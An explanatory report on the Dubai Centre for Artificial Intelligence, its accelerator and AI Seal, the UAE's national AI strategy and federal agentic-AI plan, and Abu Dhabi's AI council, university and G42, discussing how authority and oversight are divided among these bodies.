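# The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence in the UAE's AI Strategy and Governance

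## What the Dubai centre is and what authority it has

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, including Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Each emirate has a hereditary ruler and its own government, and a federal government covers the whole country. By custom, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, now Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's President, and the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is its Prime Minister.

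The 1971 constitution assigns the federal government certain subjects, including foreign affairs, defence and the main bodies of civil and criminal law, and leaves the rest to the emirates. Artificial intelligence (AI) is not one of the listed subjects, so the federal government and the emirates each handle the parts of it that fall under their existing powers. The federal government negotiates internationally and makes national law. It also has a national AI strategy running to 2031 and a Minister of State for AI, Omar Al Olama. Dubai mostly decides for itself how its hospitals, police and licensing offices buy and use AI.

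The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI, or "the centre") is a Dubai government body that helps the emirate's departments adopt AI. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince, launched it in June 2023. He chairs the trustees of the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), the government foundation that oversees the centre, and he also chairs Dubai's Executive Council, in effect the emirate's cabinet. He has since become the UAE's deputy prime minister and minister of defence. Because he makes announcements for both Dubai and the UAE, a Dubai project is easily mistaken for a national one.

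The Dubai Media Office's launch statement, *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, put four bodies in charge of carrying out the centre's strategies: the DFF, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, the Dubai Media Council, and Digital Dubai, the emirate's authority for digital government. In a later document, the centre called itself a joint venture of the DFF, Digital Dubai and the utility, but also listed all four bodies as overseers. More recent announcements place the centre under the DFF, so it makes sense to treat the DFF as the parent.

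The same statement promised that the centre would "develop legislation on modern technology" and study the ethical and social effects of generative AI, but the centre probably can't make rules itself. The statement cites no law or decree that gives the centre powers over anyone. Laws in Dubai come from the ruler, so an office like this could at most help draft them. The centre's published account of its first year mostly covers pilots, training, competitions and events, and lists no rules that the centre made.

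### From a department's problem to a tested product

The centre began in August 2023 by setting up small AI task forces in about 30 of the departments it wanted to change. Saeed Al Falasi, the centre's director, said in the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI to establish dedicated taskforces within 30 government entities* that the teams would study project ideas and explore policies for government use of AI. Members learned what generative AI is, then how to choose and write up a "use case", a specific job that a department wants AI to do. Executives had separate sessions on putting the use cases into practice.

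Those use cases feed the accelerator, which is the centre's main machine. It works roughly like this:

1. A department describes a problem, such as a call centre that answers too slowly.
2. Technology companies apply to work on the problems, and a committee that includes AI experts evaluates their projects.
3. The chosen companies build prototypes with the department's staff. In the first round this took eight weeks, in Dubai.
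4. Some of the prototypes go forward as pilots or further development, and the companies show them to officials at a demonstration day.

The companies keep all their intellectual property, so a department that wants to keep using a product after testing it presumably has to negotiate a contract.

In the first round, 615 startups from 55 countries applied and 30 won places, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI’s Accelerator Programs attract 615 startups from 55 countries*. One track covered government services and the other covered media and communications. Accounts of the results differ. The Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence hosts AI Majlis for 33 government teams* says the companies had worked on more than 100 challenges from 33 departments, and that 72 joint projects "will be developed". The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *DCAI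 Impact Report* counts 28 companies, 30 departments, 104 use cases and 72 "approved pilots", but on the same page it calls the 72 "pilot executions". A planned project, an approved pilot and a pilot that has run are different things, and none of them is a service that residents use today.

The second round drew more than 1,300 applications, including some from large firms such as IBM, Capgemini and the Emirati telecoms group e&. Departments submitted 105 use cases, of which 15 were chosen for development, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Second Edition of the DCAI Accelerator Program*. That is one in seven, which is much more selective than 72 pilots from 104 use cases, and probably better. The products shown at the end included assistants for call-centre staff, a system for positioning ambulances and a tool for patients to assess their own symptoms. The Dubai Media Office's closing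 announcement, *DCAI showcases new wave of AI solutions transforming government services*, does not give the number of products that departments went on to adopt.

Between the two rounds, Dubai created the permanent post of chief AI officer. The post comes from the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, a plan for the whole emirate that Sheikh Hamdan launched in April 2024. CDO Magazine's *All Dubai Government Entities to get Chief AI Officers* (2024) gives the plan's targets as 100 billion dirhams (about $27 billion) of extra economic output and a 50% rise in productivity. The Blueprint calls for a chief AI officer in every government department, and Sheikh Hamdan appointed the first 22 that June. These officers may matter more than anything else the centre has been involved in, because they work inside the departments that run the services and hold the budgets. The centre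 brings them together and gathers their complaints and ideas, but they are not its staff.

The centre also trains the public through its One Million Prompters project, which aims to teach a million people over three years to write good instructions for AI systems.

Nearly every figure above comes from the centre, the DFF or the Dubai government's media office. At its launch, the centre aimed to train 1,000 government employees, start dozens of pilots and support more than 20 startups. By its own count, it met the aims for pilots and startups within a year. For training, the impact report gives a figure of 202 task force members but no total for employees trained.

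The report also contains errors that a careful outside reader would have caught. Its timeline puts the first AI Majlis, a regular meeting of departments, in March 2023, three months before the centre existed. According to the report, Dubai.AI, a chatbot that Digital Dubai built with the centre, grew out of the 72 pilots, but the report dates the chatbot to October 2023 and the pilots' launch to November. The text under "Top 20 AI Use Cases" is copied from the description of a prompt-writing contest.

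Neither the impact report nor the accelerator announcements cite an outside evaluation. The newest official figure is from June 2026, when a committee under Sheikh Hamdan heard that the centre had delivered "over 108,000 hours of work support", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs meeting of the Higher Committee*. The statement does not define this phrase, which could mean hours saved or hours of help given. It would be more useful to know how many of the original 72 pilots are still running.

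### Who writes the rules

In April 2025, during Dubai AI Week, Digital Dubai published an AI Policy for Government Entities. The press release, carried by the business news site Zawya, presents it as one framework for every department. The policy stresses explainability (officials should be able to explain a system's decisions), interoperability (systems in different departments should work together), human-centricity and "proactive governance". The release does not mention a penalty for departments that ignore the policy or an inspector to check compliance. The policy may well bind departments in practice, given who backs it, but the announcement alone is not enough to establish that.

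The centre had an indirect role in the policy, which grew out of a promise the government made at the AI Retreat of June 2024. The centre counts that event among its own projects. So the centre convened the people who asked for a policy, and Digital Dubai issued it. This division of labour mostly holds elsewhere, though Digital Dubai builds and promotes AI as well as regulating it.

The Dubai Electronic Security Center (DESC) issues security rules. It is part of Digital Dubai and, despite the similar name, is separate from the DFF's centre. Its Information Security Regulation sets security practices and controls for all Dubai government departments (ME News, *Dubai Electronic Security Center, part of Digital Dubai, to launch Information Security*). In September 2024, DESC added a policy on the security of AI systems (w.media, *Dubai Electronic Security Center launches Dubai AI Security Policy*,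 2024).

The best argument that the centre has real authority is the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for AI companies that it launched in January 2025. Companies licensed to operate in Dubai can apply online for free. The centre's staff classify each applicant by its business activities. Approved companies receive a serial number that buyers can look up and a grade of E, D, C, B, A or S, from lowest to highest.

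According to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025) page, the certification process ensures that only businesses that "genuinely provide AI technology" get the certificate, and the tiers reflect each company's contribution to Dubai's economy. The criteria that officials have published fit that description, covering what the company does, how many AI specialists it employs, its current and planned projects, and whom it works with. Officials say the Seal upholds high standards of quality and security, but none of these criteria involves running a company's product to see whether it gives false answers, leaks personal data or treats some applicants worse than others. IBM and e& were among the first to reach tier S. A buyer can infer from this that they are large, real and important to Dubai, which is useful when hundreds of firms have started to call themselves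 AI companies, but not whether a particular chatbot is trustworthy.

Does a company need the Seal to win government work? The accounts conflict:

- At the launch, Gulf News' *‘AI Seal’ now mandatory for UAE, Dubai government partnerships* reported that partners in UAE and Dubai government projects must have it.
- In a later report, Gulf News' *UAE goes AI*, the same newspaper described the Seal as "not currently mandatory" but likely to become a condition. By then 325 companies had applied, out of about 800 AI companies that the government had identified, according to Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal*.
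- The emirate's finance department "urged" other departments to give AI contracts only to Seal holders, and in the same statement, the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*, also called the Seal a "requirement".

The finance department's statement is the most useful of these because it shows where the force comes from. It invokes a directive from Sheikh Hamdan and a 2020 law on government contracts. As the department summarises that law, it limits contracts to companies with a UAE licence and registration that have authorisation to supply the goods or services in question. It predates the Seal by more than four years. So the likeliest reading is that a Dubai department which hires an uncertified AI supplier is defying a strong instruction from the people who control its money, and may or may not be breaking a law. Either way,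 the centre decides who gets the certificate, while the crown prince and the finance department make the certificate matter. (The mention of UAE projects in the first Gulf News report is doubtful. A Dubai office cannot, on its own authority, tell a federal ministry whom to hire.)

### How the work spread to other bodies

Since late 2025 Dubai has launched several large AI initiatives, and the centre leads only some of the work.

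In October 2025 Sheikh Hamdan approved a Dubai AI Acceleration Taskforce to coordinate the departments' plans and speed up decisions. He did so as chairman of the Higher Committee for Future Technology Development and the Digital Economy, a Dubai body that outranks the centre. The taskforce followed from talks the centre had held with chief AI officers from 27 departments about what was holding them back, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai’s digital transformation* (2025). The committee also approved a shared computing platform so that each department would not have to build its own. By June 2026, 27 departments had used it.

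In May 2026, Dubai launched an agentic AI programme for private companies. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions by themselves instead of only answering questions. Sheikh Hamdan assigned the programme to the Dubai Chamber of Commerce, which has two years to train business councils, set up incubators for new companies and create funds. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector* mentions the centre only as an example of something Dubai had launched earlier. The plan that followed in June set targets of reaching 295,000 companies, delivering 100 specialised AI assistants and helping to found 50 agentic AI firms. In September, the Chamber's parent body, Dubai Chambers, paid for a Euronews advertising feature, *Dubai launches Agentic AI training drive for 14,000 businesses* (2026). Reaching all 14,000 would cover about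 5% of the 295,000 companies.

The centre's own work on AI agents is for government. In October 2026 the DFF announced a programme, which the centre runs with Digital Dubai and DESC, to prototype public services based on AI agents. According to Al Bayan's *«دبي للمستقبل» تطوّر الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), 33 departments will take part in the first phase, the organisers will screen more than 300 use cases, and the companies involved will be holders of the Dubai AI Seal. The programme resembles the earlier accelerator, but it uses newer technology and involves DESC, the security regulator, from the start. DESC's chief executive, Yousef Al Shaibani, stressed in the announcement that security could not be an afterthought.

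Six weeks later, on November 18, Sheikh Hamdan approved a much bigger project, the City AI Agent. A resident would state a need once, and AI agents would arrange everything required across the departments involved. On the same day he launched 93 agents for the government's internal paperwork in human resources, finance and procurement. The projected savings apply only to these agents, which officials expect to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year across 85 government bodies, saving 812,000 working hours and 151 million dirhams, as Saseendran reported in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (2026). That is less than a minute and a half saved per task, so the tasks must be small clerical steps, and the forecast is believable for that kind of work.

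What is the centre's part in the City AI Agent? The approval came at an event that the DFF organised, and Hamad Al Mansoori, the head of Digital Dubai, explained the initiative as a move to a government designed around AI. The services that come out of the centre's October programme could plausibly become pieces of it. But a single agent that works across every department depends on shared data and shared systems, and those are Digital Dubai's territory. It would be a surprise if the centre led it. (The federal government has its own plan to move half of its operations to agentic AI, and that is a separate project again.)

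### A department wants a chatbot

Suppose that a Dubai department which issues building permits wants to buy a chatbot to answer applicants' questions.

A department with a problem would first ask its own chief AI officer, who can take it to the centre. The centre can put the problem into its agentic services programme, describe what other departments have tried, or help find suppliers with the Seal. In each case the centre is only giving advice or making introductions, and the department remains the buyer.

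Other offices set the rules. Digital Dubai's AI policy covers how the department should use the system, and DESC's security regulation and AI security policy cover how to protect it. If the chatbot runs on an outside company's cloud, as most do, a further DESC standard applies. Compliance is mandatory for any provider that wants to offer cloud services to Dubai's government, according to Salesforce's page for customers, *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Standard* (2025). The finance department's instruction on the Seal governs the choice of supplier.

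Several things can stop the purchase before anyone signs. The department can change its mind. It cannot use a cloud provider that does not meet DESC's standard. If it follows the finance department's instruction, it also cannot buy from a supplier without the Seal, and this is the only point at which a decision by the centre could stop the deal. But that decision would depend on whether the company looked like a real AI business, not on whether its chatbot had given people wrong information about fire exits.

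If the chatbot is already in service and starts giving wrong answers about fire exits, the department can switch it off. Sheikh Hamdan, as chairman of the Executive Council, could surely order it to. DESC might be able to step in if the fault were a security breach, but a wrong answer about fire exits is not obviously one. Digital Dubai could cite its policy, but the policy's announcement describes no power to take a system out of service. The centre's page on the Seal describes no such power either, so the centre would most likely help the department find a better chatbot.

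## The national AI strategy, the minister and the centre's place under them

The federal AI strategy is more than five years older than the Dubai centre. The government announced it in October 2017, the month it made Omar Al Olama, then 27, the world's first minister for AI, and the Cabinet approved it in 2019. The text, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* ("Strategy 2031"), seems to date from 2018, after the announcement, since it schedules courses for the last quarter of that year. It aims to make the UAE one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, as a step towards being the best country in the world by 2071, the federation's hundredth year.

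### Where the 335 billion dirhams come from

The headline figure in Strategy 2031 is "up to" 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of extra growth. The strategy team calculated this itself, using each industry's output from the national accounts and its own review of AI applications to estimate what existing technology could add. It assumed that every industry would automate as fully as it could. The total came to 26% of the country's output at the time.

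The figure is therefore a ceiling rather than a forecast. The calculation contains no date, although the minister's foreword puts the figure next to the 2031 goal. The consultancy PwC had forecast 353 billion dirhams by 2030, based on yearly productivity growth. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and a note in the strategy calls their closeness "almost a coincidence".

The team also used the figures to choose priority sectors, sometimes loosely. It chose tourism partly because of a possible gain of 136 billion dirhams in services and trade, a much larger part of the economy than tourism. It argued that AI built for tourists would spread to other services.

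The strategy cites an estimate that automation on this scale could affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis, but warns that such predictions may prove wrong. About 70% of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector.

The OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025) lists the strategy as not having been evaluated. The UAE's own contact point submitted this entry to a database of national policies.

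### Eight objectives, and which of them the centre serves

The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which has federal members and members from every emirate, is in charge of overseeing Strategy 2031 as a whole. The strategy does not assign each objective to a particular body. The AI Office, which is the minister's own staff, does much of the practical work, and the OECD entry lists it as responsible for both developing and implementing the strategy.

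| Objective | What the strategy proposes | The centre's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reputation as an AI destination | A "UAI" brand and a seal for good AI companies | Serves it, through the Dubai AI Seal and events |
| 2. AI in priority sectors | Pilots in energy, transport, tourism, health and cybersecurity, some of them with the AI Office | Touches it when a department's problem falls in one of these sectors |
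| 3. A "fertile ecosystem" for AI | A startup accelerator under the AI Office, and incentives for foreign firms | Serves it, through the accelerator |
| 4. AI in government services | National challenges, with the Council finding places to use AI | Serves it most directly |
| 5. Talent | Courses for the public, students and officials, many from the AI Office | Serves it, through training |
| 6. Research | A virtual institute, visiting thinkers and a digital library | Does not touch it |
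| 7. Data and infrastructure | A data-sharing programme and secure storage | Hardly touches it; in Dubai this is Digital Dubai's field |
| 8. Governance and regulation | A review of national rules by the Council, and work towards an international panel | Touches it only by bringing officials together |

The national seal in the first row was meant to reward "safe, efficient, verified AI technology", and one of its four levels was for products, whereas Dubai's Seal covers only companies. If Dubai's Seal was based on the national one, it dropped the product level, which would have helped buyers most.

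The centre can serve one of the strategy's objectives without answering to the strategy. Strategy 2031 was written before the centre existed, and the centre's launch statement put four Dubai bodies and no federal body in charge of its work. The nearest thing to a federal chain of command is the Council's job of overseeing implementation "throughout all emirates". But the strategy describes cooperation between federal and local bodies, and it gives the Council no power to instruct a Dubai department. The centre is aligned with the strategy, but a claim that it sits under the strategy would need a decree to support it.

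### One minister, several offices

Al Olama is a federal minister with a good deal of work in Dubai. UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* lists more than a dozen positions, of which these matter most here:

- Minister of State for AI since 2017, with the digital economy and remote work added to the title in 2020. This gives him a seat in the Cabinet.
- Chairman of the AI and Blockchain Council, the body that oversees Strategy 2031.
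- Director General of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023. The office is part of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and the post puts him close to Sheikh Mohammed's daily business.
- Trustee and Deputy Managing Director of the DFF. Here he helps run the foundation that oversees the centre.
- Vice-chairman of the Higher Committee for Future Technology and Digital Economy, the Dubai body under Sheikh Hamdan that approved the AI Acceleration Taskforce.

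The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* also lists him as Director General of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office from 2023. In that post he would manage the office of the man who launches most of Dubai's AI projects.

He is certainly still the minister, since newspapers reported his speeches under that title in October 2026. His other posts are less certain because neither profile has a date. The Cabinet's profile omits the Crown Prince's Office, which is weak evidence that he has left it, but it also omits his newest and probably most important job, so it may be out of date.

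Al Olama's job is now to lead the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which Sheikh Mohammed announced in June 2026. For nearly nine years before that, he had a title, a council and an office, but no agency. The authority reports to the Cabinet and combines the AI Office, the Emirates Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, as Ata reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. Aldane, in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority*, describes it as a merger of existing capabilities into one national body. Its tasks include developing AI legislation, running government data platforms and advancing the national AI strategy.

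### People or law?

The national strategy and the Dubai centre seem to be linked more through people than through law. Al Olama is the clearest example. Sheikh Mohammed and Sheikh Hamdan each hold federal and Dubai posts, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the federal Minister of Cabinet Affairs, has also served as the DFF's managing director. In April 2026 the Cabinet put the DFF's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, on the board of the federal Emirates Development Bank.

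If the Cabinet repealed Strategy 2031, the centre would probably carry on as before, because its instructions come from Dubai. But if these officials each worked for only one government, the centre would have to learn about federal plans through letters and committees, and the two programmes would probably diverge.

The formal links are getting stronger, though. Ata lists "ensuring alignment between federal and local entities" among the new authority's responsibilities, and in April the Cabinet approved a policy on sharing government data that covers both levels. Whether the authority can require anything of a Dubai department depends on the wording of its founding law. "Alignment" sounds like coordination, but a strong data-sharing rule could bind Dubai in practice because digital services need the data.

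### A strategy, a charter and a law

A strategy sets goals for the government that writes it, a charter sets out voluntary principles, and a law creates enforceable duties.

On privacy, Strategy 2031 promises a data-sharing programme and secure data storage. The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, from 2024, makes privacy a top priority. The federal data protection law of 2021 goes further by giving people rights, including a right to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them. A person with a grievance can use the law but can do little with the charter beyond quoting it.

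The charter's twelve principles include safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight, along with broader hopes such as "peaceful coexistence with AI". On oversight, it stresses the "irreplaceable value of human judgment" in correcting errors and biases. On safety, according to the UAE Government's page about the charter, the country "encourages" modifying or removing systems that pose risks. That wording is weak for systems that are hurting people, and the page mentions no enforcer or penalty. The last principle is that developers and users should obey treaties and local laws, which already applied to them.

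The UAE does not seem to have a general AI law like the European Union's AI Act, and writing AI legislation is one of the new authority's tasks. Until such legislation is in place, AI falls under the same laws as other software, including those on data protection, cybercrime, contract and damages. A few narrower rules deal with autonomous systems directly. Dubai has had a law on self-driving vehicles since 2023, and in the same year the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, adopted a regulation on autonomous systems that process personal data.

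The data protection law also has a large gap, because it does not apply to government data or to government authorities that process personal data. A bank that uses software to make decisions about its customers can therefore face duties that a ministry doing the same thing does not.

### Half of the federal government in two years

That gap has mattered more since April 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed announced a plan to move 50% of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The agents would perform tasks and make decisions autonomously. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the President's brother, oversees the plan, and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce implementing it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

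The announcements do not specify how the target of half will be measured. Counting services would give a different result from counting transactions, since a ministry can convert dozens of rarely used services and leave its busiest one alone. The deadline is also unclear. Two years from April 2026 is April 2028, but in mid-October Al Olama still described the target as one for the next two years, and he spoke only of services.

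During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on how well and how quickly they adopt the new system, and on their mastery of AI tools. The Prime Minister's list of criteria does not include wrong decisions, complaints or successful appeals. The plan promises a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, which could catch such problems. But a minister who knows he will be judged on speed, and isn't sure whether he will be judged on errors, has an obvious reason to hurry.

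The first four agents came in May, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. They cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. From the descriptions in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026), these seem fairly cautious choices, because none of the agents obviously decides a person's case alone. The customer service agent finds information for human staff, and the tax agent helps to verify data and review returns.

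In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop organised by the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project to start the plan's "strategic track". The track has seven pillars, including strategy, foresight, policies, government performance and innovation, according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Agentic AI* (2026). These look more like kinds of government work that agents are supposed to improve than safeguards. At the workshop, the senior official Huda Al Hashimi summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* reports that the plan has since moved into another phase.

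In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI in government, along with FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure. Faisal (2026) reported in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud were among the first 17 partners. Although Sheikh Hamdan oversaw their joining, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026), FedAI is a federal platform, not a Dubai one.

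Al Gergawi is responsible for making ministries meet the target. He also heads the ministry that contains the Prime Minister's Office, where Al Olama, the AI minister, is Director General. Al Olama's authority is responsible for what the ministries will need, such as data platforms, shared digital services and eventually laws, and it coordinates policies that support agentic AI. His role is more to build the plan's systems and write its rules than to direct it. That may be the more lasting role, since the taskforce has a two-year deadline and the authority does not. The drawback is that the same agency promotes agents and drafts the rules for them.

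The plan does not bind Dubai's departments, such as its police and licensing offices, because its rollout covers "ministries and federal entities". Dubai has its own agent projects, under its own officials. But Dubai's ruler set the federal target, so a Dubai director general would be unwise to ignore it.

### Does adoption outrun oversight?

Critics of the plan worry that the agents will be in use before anyone can check them properly. Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reports experts' warnings that governance has to move from policy documents to operational controls. These controls are built into the system, such as a limit on what an agent may approve or a log that an auditor can read. They can enforce human oversight, which a charter alone cannot, by making an agent stop and wait for a human.

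The order of events partly supports the critics. The government set its target in April and launched its first agents in May. In June it announced the authority that would develop AI legislation, and the Cabinet approved the full strategy only in November.

The government's reply is, roughly, that oversight should start early without becoming restrictive. In October, Al Olama said the UAE would not put the brakes on AI and called its position balanced, Al Bayan reported. A week later, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *Omar Al Olama*, the minister argued that AI must earn trust, through oversight matched to the risk, before it gets broader powers to decide. The cautious choice of the first four agents fits that principle, but a promise to convert half the government by a fixed date fits it less well, because trust may take longer than two years to earn.

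His most concrete answer is a "control tower" for the federal government's agents. The newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported that the system records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and that staff and other AI systems can audit the records continuously. Sky News Arabia (2026) presented this as the first time the UAE had revealed the system.

The tower is an operational control of the kind critics asked for. If most agents run on FedAI, collecting their records in one place should be fairly easy. Al Olama's description leaves open whether the tower can halt an agent or only record what went wrong, and how many decisions a human reviews. How much the tower helps will depend on both. With millions of actions to check, the staff will depend heavily on the auditing AI, which can also make mistakes. Publishing the number of errors the tower catches would do more for public trust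 than publishing another set of principles.

### An agent turns down an application

Suppose a federal ministry lets an AI agent decide applications for income support. A widow applies, and the agent refuses her within seconds because an old record still shows her late husband's salary as household income.

The agent cannot be held legally responsible for the error because it is not a legal person. The company that built it may be liable to the ministry under their contract, but the widow is not a party to it. The refusal is the ministry's own decision, whatever software produced it, so the ministry is accountable to her, under a minister who answers to the Prime Minister. She would complain to the ministry first and, if that failed, could challenge the decision in the federal courts, which hear disputes between individuals and the federal government.

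Winning may be harder. The right to object to automated decisions doesn't help her, because the data protection law exempts government authorities. She can cite the charter's principle of human oversight, but it doesn't entitle her to a human reviewer. The control tower may hold a record of exactly why the agent refused her, which would be her best evidence if the ministry or a court let her see it. In April the Cabinet made digital records the official source of core data for government services, so she may have to get her digital record corrected before anyone will reconsider the refusal.

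Officials are still working out the principles for cases like hers. The UAE and the World Economic Forum are developing principles for how governments use AI to plan and make decisions, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE and WEF to draw up global rules for AI*. In the meantime, it would help to let an agent approve an application by itself but require a named official to sign every refusal.

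## Abu Dhabi's council, university and AI company

The Dubai centre helps departments use AI made by others. Much of the UAE's capacity to make AI is in Abu Dhabi, which has most of the country's oil and its largest investment funds. Three bodies there are easy to confuse with the centre or with each other. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) is a government body that sets policy and directs investment. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) teaches and does research. G42 is a company that builds AI systems and data centres.

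### AIATC: policy and money

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed created AIATC by law in January 2024. He is the UAE's President, but he issued this law as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, so AIATC is an emirate body and has no authority over Dubai. Even specialists can miss this. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies the law as national. (The AI and Blockchain Council, which oversees Strategy 2031, is a separate, federal body.)

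AIATC develops and carries out Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Digital Policy Alert adds that it draws up financing plans, chooses investment priorities and can start its own research and investment projects. In March 2024, within two months of its creation, it announced MGX, a technology investment company with G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala as founding partners, according to UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MGX has since invested in companies including OpenAI.

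AIATC's power to regulate is less clear. A later announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*, credits it with driving "regulation" as well as policy. But the official announcements don't describe any power to license AI models or to inspect or fine companies.

The council began with six members and now has eleven. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the President's brother, chairs it, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, is his deputy. When Sheikh Tahnoon took the post, he was already the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of two sovereign funds, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024).

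### MBZUAI: research with a state budget

MBZUAI has the clearest legal basis of the three, because its founding law is public. Law No. 25 of 2019, printed in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019), makes it a legal person attached to Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. The Executive Council approves the university's budget, and its chairman appoints the trustees, who must set the university's policy in line with that of the emirate and the country. So the university can sign contracts and set up companies, but it is less independent of the government than a private university might be.

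The university is funded first by an annual grant from the Abu Dhabi government. The law also allows fees, investment income, donations and research money from companies. Emarat Al Youm reported in November 2026 that, thanks to government support, students on every programme except the applied AI master's get full scholarships.

The university works on language, robotics and computer vision, and has a joint research programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT News describes as an effort to speed up the use of AI on scientific and social problems. It also does some safety research. In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), Wang, Li, Han and colleagues collected 939 requests that a responsible language model should refuse and tried them on six models. A later MBZUAI project made an Arabic test set and judged the answers on political topics twice, from a government's point of view and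 from the opposition's. This design is clever, and slightly surprising for a state university in a monarchy. Such research usefully gives the country people who know how to test a model, though the university can't require anyone to test theirs.

### G42: a company close to the state

G42 was founded in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it and Peng Xiao is its chief executive. Its investors include Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and whose president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 is private in that it is not listed on a stock exchange, but the word is misleading because outsiders can't easily tell how much of the company belongs to the state, to the ruling family or to anyone else.

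G42's best-known model is Jais, which it released in 2023 with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. There is far less Arabic than English text to train on, so the developers mixed 116 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic with 279 billion of English and computer code, hoping that what the model learned from the English would carry over to Arabic. In 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and other reasoning. It is small by current standards, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Neither model was among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Falcon models, which people sometimes credit to G42, come from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre.

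G42's data centres are more important internationally than its models. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, is for Stargate UAE, a group of data centres that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate. The partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026.

### The same few people

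The three bodies have different legal forms, but some of the same people run them:

| Person | AIATC | MBZUAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chairman | | Chairman |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Among the first trustees | Chief executive |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general | Has chaired the trustees | Heads Mubadala, an investor |

One advantage of this is that if AIATC decides Abu Dhabi needs a new data centre, the people who would pay for it and build it are already on the council. But this also means the council responsible for AI policy includes the chairman and the chief executive of the company that the policy would affect most.

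No one from the Dubai centre, the DFF or Al Olama's ministry is on AIATC. However, Sultan Al Jaber and Mohamed Al Suwaidi were federal ministers, for industry and investment respectively, when the Abu Dhabi Media Office listed them as new council members in February 2025. Al Olama's profile on MBZUAI's website lists his federal and DFF posts but none at the university.

### How they compare with the Dubai centre

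| | Legal basis | Money | Computing power | Building models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai centre | Launch statement cites no law | Dubai government bodies | Departments have a shared platform, which a higher committee approved | Helps other companies build products |
| AIATC | Abu Dhabi law of 2024 | Directs public investment | Plans it | No |
| MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi law of 2019 | Annual government grant, plus fees and research money | Research machines, and its partners' supercomputers | Yes |
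| G42 | A company | Investors and customers | Large data centres, in the UAE and abroad | Yes |

MBZUAI and G42 build their own models, and AIATC directs public investment. The centre does neither, and it doesn't need to for work such as helping a permit department choose a chatbot. It is therefore very unlikely to be involved if the UAE ever trains a dangerous model.

### Does Abu Dhabi build AI and Dubai apply it?

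People often describe the UAE this way, and its largest AI projects fit the description. Jais, Falcon and Stargate UAE are all Abu Dhabi projects, while Dubai is known for accelerators, chief AI officers and AI agents for government paperwork.

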